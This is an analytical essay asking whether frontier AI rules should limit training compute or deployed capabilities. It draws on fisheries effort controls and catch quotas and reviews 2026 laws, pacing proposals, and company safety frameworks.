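# Should frontier AI rules limit training compute or deployed capabilities? Evidence from fisheries regulation

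## How fishing rules and AI rules limit inputs, outputs or uses

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current AI technology. A handful of companies train such models, at great expense. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate them because an ability that makes a model useful to a chemist or a programmer may also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. To limit this danger, a government can restrict the inputs used to build a model, above all computing power. It can also restrict a model based on the capabilities it turns out to have, or restrict what people use it for.

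Fisheries regulators have faced a similar choice for decades. They can limit inputs, such as boats and days at sea, or they can limit the catch, such as tonnes of cod. They have done both often enough to leave a long record of results. How much of that record applies to AI depends on what corresponds to these inputs and catches in AI, which is less obvious than it seems.

### Why open access leads to overfishing

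Suppose anyone with a boat may fish a stock of cod. More boats join as long as fishing pays better than other work. Each new boat leaves fewer fish for the others, but its owner keeps its whole catch and bears only a small part of that loss. Boats therefore keep joining well after the fleet as a whole would do better with fewer, and they stop when the average boat makes no profit. Pope, in *Input and Output Controls*, a chapter for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), treats a fishery that just breaks even as the good outcome. In the bad outcome, boats catch so many fish before the fish can breed that the stock collapses.

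Gulland's *Control of the Amount of Fishing by Catch Limits*, an FAO paper from the early 1980s, gives figures for a simplified fishery. Without regulation, the fishery settles at 125 vessels, which together catch 56,000 tons a year. With 76 vessels, it would yield 60,000 tons, and the average catch per vessel would rise from about 450 tons to about 790. The other 49 vessels add fuel and crew costs while reducing the total catch. Gulland warned that almost no real fishery fits this model so neatly. Whale stocks come fairly close, but the history of whaling is not considered a success.

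Governments have two main ways to hold fishing below the level it would settle at on its own. One is effort control, which limits inputs such as boats, gear or days at sea. Pope defines effort as capacity multiplied by use, so 20 similar boats allowed to fish 100 days each make 2,000 boat-days. If boats carry different amounts of gear, the regulator has to count that too. In simpler fisheries, it may count only fish traps or people.

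A catch quota limits the amount of fish taken. The limit for the whole fleet is the total allowable catch, which officials usually set each year from scientists' estimates of the stock. In practice they tend to count landings, the fish that boats bring ashore. Pope points out that this is the wrong quantity if the aim is to protect the stock, because crews may throw a substantial part of the catch back into the sea, and most of those fish die.

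When regulators set only a total allowable catch, every crew also races to take as much as it can before the fleet reaches the limit, and the open season keeps getting shorter. Gulland recalls the "Whaling Olympics", in which fleets competed for a single undivided quota and lost most of the profit it might have protected. The usual remedy is the catch share, a portion of the total that the regulator assigns to one fisher or group, who can sometimes sell it.

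One equation connects these rules:

catch = catchability × effort × stock

Catchability is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort removes. If it is 0.0001 per boat-day, one boat takes one ten-thousandth of the fish in a day. If the fleet fishes for 2,000 boat-days and the stock is 100,000 tonnes, the catch is 0.0001 × 2,000 × 100,000 = 20,000 tonnes, a fifth of the stock. This formula treats the stock as constant through the season. If nothing replaces the fish the boats catch, they fish a smaller stock later in the season, and the total catch is about 18,100 tonnes. The formula is therefore an approximation that works best when the fleet takes a small fraction of the stock.

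An effort control fixes the amount of fishing effort, but the catch can still change. It protects the stock as intended only while catchability stays constant, and catchability tends to rise as boats get better engines, nets and fish-finders and catch more in each permitted day. This gradual rise is called gear creep, effort creep or technological creep. Some of it is a reaction to the rule itself. A skipper with a limited number of days has a reason to buy a more powerful boat. This is input substitution, which means using more of an unregulated input to make up for a regulated one. A catch quota avoids both problems because it fixes the catch directly, but it requires the regulator to know how many fish are in the sea.

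### From training run to release

A frontier model consists largely of weights, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets these weights through training, first adjusting them as a very large body of text, code and other data runs through the model. Further training includes fine-tuning, which uses narrower material, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns good scores on tasks the model attempts.

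The developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, then test the model internally to find out what it can do, including whether it could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and add safeguards. By this stage the company may already be using the model for its own work. Under California law, deployment begins when the developer lets outsiders use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving it to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation does not count. After deployment, the model runs each time a customer sends a request. The computing power it uses while running is called inference compute.

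Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. People easily confuse FLOP, a count, with FLOP per second, a speed. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while a hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

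A law can set an amount of training compute as a threshold or as a cap. Developers may exceed a compute threshold, but legal duties apply when they do, whereas they may not exceed a compute cap. If the figure is 10^26 FLOP, a company planning a run ten times as large can go ahead under a threshold if it meets the duties, but cannot go ahead under a cap. People who favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI systems, have a reason to want a cap, because a threshold slows a developer only by the time and money that compliance takes.

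Rules can also apply to the finished model. A capability limit depends on what a model can do, usually as measured by tests. The US government came close to imposing one in June 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, says the government issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. A use rule depends on what people use a model for, whatever its size or general ability. For example, the EU's ban on social scoring covers small programs as well as frontier models.

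### What the enacted laws require

Four enacted laws use training compute to identify the models they regulate most closely. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

The three American laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 came first, and its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shares whole paragraphs with the New York bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) and with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three also impose their heavier duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

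| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | In force | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Public report at each release; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million: published safety framework and risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
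| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Public report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: framework and risk assessments as in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit above $500 million | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

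Illinois is the first state to require an audit, and this is the main new feature of its law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

None of the four laws caps compute. A developer that meets the duties may train a model as large as it can afford. The New York and Illinois laws come closest to a restriction, because they bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement resembles a licence, but it covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and neither law provides for the state to refuse one because a model is too large. Pope describes similar fishing licences, which an owner could get by filling in a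 form and paying a nominal fee. They helped with statistics but did not limit fishing unless the government also closed the list to new entrants. In fisheries terms, the AI laws of 2026 set up a register of large vessels and require safety paperwork from those on it, but do not yet control fishing effort.

A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go further. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The bill would restrict an input, but only for one use, so a lab's total compute could still grow.

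The number of models above the existing thresholds is uncertain because developers do not always publish their training compute. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's threshold covered about six times as many models as the American one.

The laws count only part of the computing behind a model's performance. California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It leaves out inference compute, and Ansari found that the EU threshold does too. California's definition may change, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review it every year. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the review must consider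 factors including whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP is already in dispute.

These laws use compute to determine who is covered, but most of the duties they impose are not about compute. A large developer in California must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The developer chooses those thresholds itself, though the state is considering stricter rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards in November.

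The same law aims to prevent catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

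This design leaves out smaller operators, a weakness also seen in fisheries. Pope describes countries that controlled only their larger boats, on the theory that small ones took little of the catch. The small-boat fleet then grew without limit, and modern equipment made it very good at killing fish. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

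### What stands for the catch

Training compute is closely analogous to fishing effort. Fishing effort is the capacity of the boats multiplied by the time they spend fishing, and training compute is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run. A regulator can measure either one before knowing what it will produce. Compute has the advantage of a common unit. Fishing effort lacked one, which is partly why North Atlantic governments settled on catch quotas in the 1960s. Gulland recounts that it was far from clear what mix of Portuguese dory vessels, English trawlers and Russian factory ships would provide the right amount of fishing or divide it fairly.

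Catchability then corresponds to the capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute. Gear creep corresponds to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. A company that turns to inference compute because the law restricts training compute is substituting inputs, like the skipper with the bigger boat.

Doubling the days boats spend at sea roughly doubles the catch, but no agreed measure of capability doubles when training compute doubles. AI also has no obvious counterpart to the fish stock. A company that trains a model does not reduce the capability its rivals can achieve, and if it publishes its methods, it probably makes their work easier. The reason for regulating also differs, because overfishing first hurts fishers, as each boat reduces the others' catch, while most of the people an AI-assisted attack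 would hurt are outside the AI industry.

A tonne of cod caught is at once what the fisher wants, what the regulator can weigh and what the stock has lost. In AI these are different things, so capability, use and harm could each be treated as the equivalent of the catch.

A capability limit can be compared to a catch quota, because training directly produces capability as fishing produces a catch, and a developer can test for capability before release. The comparison is imperfect because caught fish are already gone from the stock, while a capable model on a locked server may not have harmed anyone.

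Rules on use apply closer to the harm than rules on inputs or outputs. But most uses of AI are harmless or welcome, and hardly anyone wants to cap their total the way a fishery caps its total catch. Use rules are more like the limits some fisheries place on bycatch, the animals caught along with the intended species. A boat may fish as long as it avoids catching those animals.

Legislators ultimately want to reduce harm, and the American laws even quantify it. But regulators can't set a quota for harm the way they can set one for fish and close the season once the fleet has caught it. A regulator who measured only harm would find out that a limit was too loose only after people had died.

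The choice of what counts as the catch matters in practice, for example when a company trains a model, uses it for its own research and never releases it. If capability is the catch, the company made its catch when training ended. If use is the catch, it grows with every internal task, and a rule that starts at deployment misses it, just as a quota counted at the dock misses fish thrown overboard. If harm is the catch, there may be none. The American state laws take a middle course by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

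Which fisheries evidence applies to an AI rule also depends on whether the catch is compared to capability or to harm. If the catch corresponds to capability, a compute cap is an effort control and a capability limit is a quota, so evidence that quotas worked better would count in favour of capability limits. If the catch corresponds to harm, capability is an input, like engine power, and a capability limit is also an effort control, open to the same creep and substitution. The history of fishing cannot settle which comparison is right, because that depends on how AI causes harm.

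## The case for limiting training compute

Some defenders of compute rules want regulators to use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine. Others want to slow progress by restricting the computing power used to make AI more capable. Someone can accept thresholds and oppose restrictions, and the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have so far enacted only thresholds.

### A filter for finding risky models

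A regulator cannot examine every AI model closely and must choose which ones to examine before anyone knows what they can do. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best measure available for making that choice.

The case for limiting training compute rests on a chain of correlations. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that more training compute predictably lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions. These patterns are called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more able models tend to carry more risk because they can help with more dangerous misuse and more people come to rely on them. None of these correlations is tight, and Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They recommend it because the better proxies are much harder to measure.

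Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate from the model's design or from records of its hardware. Developers have to estimate it before training starts anyway, because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore ask for stronger security before there is a model to steal. Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code, whereas someone testing a model's capabilities may need access to details the developer wants to keep secret.

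A threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the compute cost of a run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

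Heim and Koessler also consider a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer that stays under it using the same methods gets a weaker, less dangerous model. By contrast, a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model less capable. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress, not evasion. The distinction matters little to a regulator, just as a skipper with better sonar kills the same number of extra fish whether or not he bought it to get around the rules.

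Because training compute is a crude proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler would use it to trigger only duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators could require a few precautions from the outset and drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler would not tie rules on hiring discrimination or copyright to compute, since small models can cause those harms too.

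The position is hard to refute because it is so modest. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests. Missing a harmful model is more dangerous, and avoiding that error depends on officials moving the threshold in time.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that stating a number of operations makes a policy's scope clear, while referring only to "advanced systems" leaves companies unsure whether the policy covers them. The article also notes that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. If a dangerous ability can appear in the same way, a test designed for the previous model may miss it, so there is some value in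 a trigger that doesn't depend on knowing what to test for. The article calls for a procedure to update the threshold as technology changes.

Training compute could matter legally even where no statute sets a threshold. A judge deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm could treat the scale of training as evidence, and an agency could do the same when assessing a threat to national security. A company that had trained one of the world's largest models would then find it harder to argue that the model's abilities surprised it.

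### Slowing progress by restricting compute

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The following week, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. The group worries most about the period when AI systems take over AI research, because progress could then become too fast for anyone to find out whether a model is safe before it helps to build the next one. As an illustration, the group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at around 40% under good regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China.

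The group describes four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could impose by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A milder rule would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Alternatively, the government could forbid companies to use models less than nine months old for AI research. The most ambitious option is a ceiling on existential risk, perhaps 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk.

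The 25% of compute set aside for safety would be hard to enforce, because most AI research probably improves safety and capability together, and a company knows better than its regulator which it is after. The AI Futures Project would avoid disputes over this by making companies publish the code and results of the research, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would then be using its own compute for a benefit it had to share with competitors. Even so, the group assumes in its model of the policy that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share for capabilities is nearer 10%.

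By November the group had a more direct proposal, which was to count all of a company's computing and cap the part used for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026).

The company first logs every job on its chips and the GPU-hours it took. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. Since some chips are faster than others, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, much as some fisheries count kilowatt-days instead of days. AI systems and human reviewers then identify which jobs are capabilities research. This includes training more capable models, experimenting with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and running models internally to support any of this work. Customer requests also count if the company later trains on them.

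The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them. The website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a report every two weeks. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects, drawn at random from those the company did not class as capabilities research.

In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Compute for detecting misuse and compute for other research each nearly triple. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up something more durable.

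In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a deliberately overbroad definition, because including a harmless project by mistake damages the policy less than missing a capabilities project. They note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They make exceptions for safety work, so that companies can still use compute for it, and for outside access to models, because it spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

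A cap on single training runs would be much easier to explain, and it would fit the thresholds already in law. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) objects that delaying large runs does not slow research on better methods between runs. The improvements accumulate, and the next approved run may produce a sudden leap. Lifland calls this a "software overhang". Meanwhile, China could steal the unused methods, or they could reach other developers by ordinary routes. A fishery would have the same problem if regulators closed the season while owners kept improving their boats.

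Larsen and Dean's cap has a different weakness. It limits capabilities research to a percentage of whatever compute the company owns, whereas a catch share is a percentage of a total that the regulator sets. Cutting capabilities research from 64% of compute to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the original amount, but a company that doubled its computing capacity every year would return to that amount in a little over two years.

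The AI Futures Project would prefer a well-run ceiling on risk to a limit on compute, because the ceiling would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. It also admits that a fixed share of compute provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is less valuable. It still argues for limiting compute because it thinks a government is less likely to mishandle or abuse the rule. Under a risk ceiling, companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile official could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company. A compute share applies to every frontier company alike, and a breach is easier to prove.

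The group finds it harder to choose between capping research compute and keeping the newest models out of AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the group's writers, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), judge the cap about as good or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows progress immediately and restricting the newest models does more in the long term.

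Others would intervene less readily. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would have the government encourage companies to move resources out of automated AI research only after that research crosses a risk threshold. Research compute may not have to fall at all. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities work. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers and spending it early on safety research lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research improves on this by no more than one percentage point. But the regulator in Gan's model must meet a deadline for every advance in capability, which limits the delay that supporters of pacing want.

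### Limits by treaty

A national cap is hard to sustain once foreign rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so slowing development only at home would provide at most a year or so of extra time. An international agreement could provide years and possibly decades.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such an agreement might control compute. National governments would first require notice of frontier training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually their own approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor these national regimes. Countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. This import ban is more like a limit on the number of boats than a limit on days at sea.

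Belfield thinks the plan is feasible partly because so few firms make the equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The plan assumes that capability will keep depending on scale. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less useful if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

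Belfield's treaty sets no absolute limit on compute, although a regulator that can refuse training runs could impose one. Enforcing a binding cap at short notice would be crude. The AI Futures Project suggests that each country might have to shut down most of its GPUs for a time. It also warns that a stockpile of compute kept out of capabilities research could cause a very fast burst of progress if the agreement collapsed.

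### Tradable days and tradable compute

Some fisheries let owners trade their permitted days or traps. *Effort rights-based management* (Squires, Maunder and colleagues, 2017) reviews such schemes, and its findings suggest how tradable compute permits might work. A government would set a yearly total of compute for capabilities research and divide it into permits. A company that wanted more would have to buy permits from another. Unlike a percentage cap, this would keep the total fixed however many chips companies bought.

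The usual economic argument for trade is that it moves permits to whoever can make the most of them, but here that is also a drawback. Squires and colleagues expect tradable fishing days to move towards more efficient boats, so the fleet catches more in the same number of days. Compute permits would probably move to the companies with the best algorithms, and capabilities would then advance faster than without trade. The starting allocation can also be too generous. Regulators often win fishers' consent by basing each allocation on past fishing, and if the fleet is already too large, this can add up to more fishing than the stock can sustain. AI companies would also have reason to press for generous permits.

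Squires and colleagues do not think effort rights give fishers better incentives than catch rights do. A crew with a fixed tonnage earns more by catching it cheaply or selling it at a higher price. In British Columbia's halibut fishery, the price paid to boats more than doubled after catch shares replaced a very short season and crews could sell their fish fresh instead of frozen. If a crew's days are fixed instead, it earns more by catching as much as possible each day, so it has a strong incentive to spend money on increasing its daily catch.

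But catch rights can be expensive to run. Scientists have to estimate the size of each stock, sometimes from research cruises, and officials may need observers on the boats and staff ashore to compare landings with quotas. Enforcing limits on effort may only require officials to count boats, inspect gear and track vessels electronically. The public tends to bear these costs, and people who compare the two systems typically overlook them. Squires and colleagues conclude that including them can make effort limits the better choice, though the answer differs from fishery to fishery.

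Effort limits also work better than catch quotas when officials misjudge the stock. In the earlier example, a fleet fishes for 2,000 boat-days and catches 20,000 of 100,000 tonnes. If there are really only 60,000 tonnes in the sea, a quota of 20,000 tonnes lets the fleet take a third of the fish, while under the effort limit the catch drops to 12,000 tonnes, still a fifth. If instead officials have the stock right but each boat-day catches 50% more than they think, the quota holds the catch at 20,000 tonnes and the effort limit lets it rise to 30,000. Squires and colleagues therefore see advantages in effort limits for squid and shrimp, whose numbers vary greatly from year to year, and in catch quotas where catchability is less certain than the size of the stock.

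Only part of this argument carries over to AI, which has no stock that could shrink. Algorithmic progress also makes it uncertain how much capability a unit of compute will yield, and in a fishery that kind of uncertainty would favour a catch quota. Supporters of compute limits can still use the argument about costs, because a regulator may be able to run a compute limit more cheaply and with fewer mistakes, even if a capability limit would be better targeted in principle.

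### What the case depends on

All these proposals assume that compute is hard to replace. If a developer can make up for lost training compute with better data, more inference compute or the output of another company's models, a limit may change how it builds a capable model without preventing it from building one. The AI Futures Project tries to prevent some of this substitution by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. A threshold can remain effective under more substitution than a cap can if officials can also designate models that fall below it, as the EU's AI Office can.

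A given amount of compute must also keep producing roughly the same level of capability, or officials must be able to adjust the limit as that level changes. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

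Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which substantially outperformed GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions after a small amount of extra training in reasoning. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have produced almost no improvement. California counts both kinds of training, but the combined total doesn't show how much more capability reasoning training adds per unit of compute. The state's yearly review can recommend a new definition to the legislature, but the reviewers would need to know which kinds of training had become more productive, and by how much.

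Compute must also be easier to check than capability. This is most plausible for a threshold, where the regulator needs to know only the size of a training run. A cap on capabilities research requires a full log of a company's computing, a judgement about the purpose of each large job, and assurance that no chips are running unreported. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

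Lifland argues that nearly every way of pacing AI needs such audits, because a company could use chips unknown to the auditors to break almost any rule. If so, capping compute saves a government money only to the extent that it can then do without capability tests. The AI Futures Project would keep the tests and use the results to adjust the compute shares.

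## The case for limiting capabilities or uses

Training compute matters to regulators only as a sign of danger, and critics of compute rules think it is too unreliable a sign to base a law on. Some would instead regulate a model once it can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer system. Others would regulate only how people use the model.

### The objection to compute

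In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast, which makes a fixed number in a law "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Hooker wrote this before any American state had enacted a compute threshold and before OpenAI released o1, which showed how much a little training in reasoning could add to a model's capabilities.

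Much of what has happened since supports Hooker. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains, a developer can now get more capability from a finished model by spending inference compute, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best. Distillation, which trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, takes much less compute than training from scratch.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with the eighteen or so that CSIS counted in May 2026. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter essay from spring 2024, argues that if officials keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability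 with less compute. If officials leave it alone, the essay argues, it will end up covering much of the industry. The essay also points out that compute is a cost, so a developer that gets by with less of it saves money, whereas a bank that stays small to escape stricter rules gives up growth.

Events in 2026 supported the use of compute in one respect. Three models that caused alarm about hacking that year, Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's Astra and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, all came from leading developers, and K3 has nearly three trillion parameters. A regulator could have used compute to identify roughly which models to examine, but not to learn what they could do. Heim and Koessler call it misguided to pit compute thresholds against capability thresholds, because capability thresholds supplement compute thresholds. Their argument is a good defence of a compute threshold that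 triggers tests, but a much weaker defence of a compute cap, which restricts a developer whatever the tests show.

The objection had its largest political success in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill the legislature had passed in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, pay for a yearly outside audit and maintain a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

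Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models may be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

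These complaints call for different remedies. A capability limit would catch a small model that turns out to be dangerous, but only a use rule would leave a large model alone when it performs a trivial task. Newsom did not choose between these remedies, and a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The newer law mostly requires transparency, though, so a badly placed threshold does less damage. Scott Wiener, who sponsored the vetoed bill, had objected to the veto on other grounds, saying in a statement from his office that companies' voluntary commitments are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

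### How a capability limit works

A regulator writes a capability limit by naming a dangerous ability, choosing a test and a threshold, and imposing a duty or a ban on any model that reaches the threshold. The American directive of June 2026 on Mythos and Fable imposed something close to a ban. The most detailed examples are AI companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have followed. Legislators in California, New York and the EU then drew on these frameworks for their own rules.

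OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main capability levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

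This rule was tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but continued testing.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it target a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach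 Critical.

OpenAI still planned to release the model soon. It had delayed parts of the work, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The Critical level therefore works like a compute threshold, not a cap. OpenAI also chose the tests and judged the results, and no score was decisive because words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement.

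Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, covers a wider range of dangers.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do about it |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filter requests and answers, control access, pay people to find ways round the safeguards, protect the weights |
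| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request |
| Carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, where people rely on the model heavily and give it access to sensitive assets | Publish an account of the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or bring about a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, strengthen security, assess the model's behaviour, publish reports for outside review |

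Only the last row has much numerical detail. A competitive cost means within a factor of five of what the staff cost. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if compute and better methods together brought a ninefold improvement in a normal year, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold improvement. For the other rows, Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and that outside bodies judge it.

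Current capability limits therefore define the ability with some care but do not specify what test result would count as having it. This may be sensible while the technology changes so fast, but it makes the limits less clear than a compute threshold.

The policy also shows the limits of a voluntary rule. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Gulland's whalers faced a similar problem, since a ship that stayed in port left more whales for the others. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July, some of which revised the thresholds. A company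 can correct a bad threshold much faster than a legislature can, but it can also loosen a good one.

### Taking the ability out

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly leave a dangerous ability in the model and control who can reach it, while Moonshot tried to weaken the ability itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within two weeks, and it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do.

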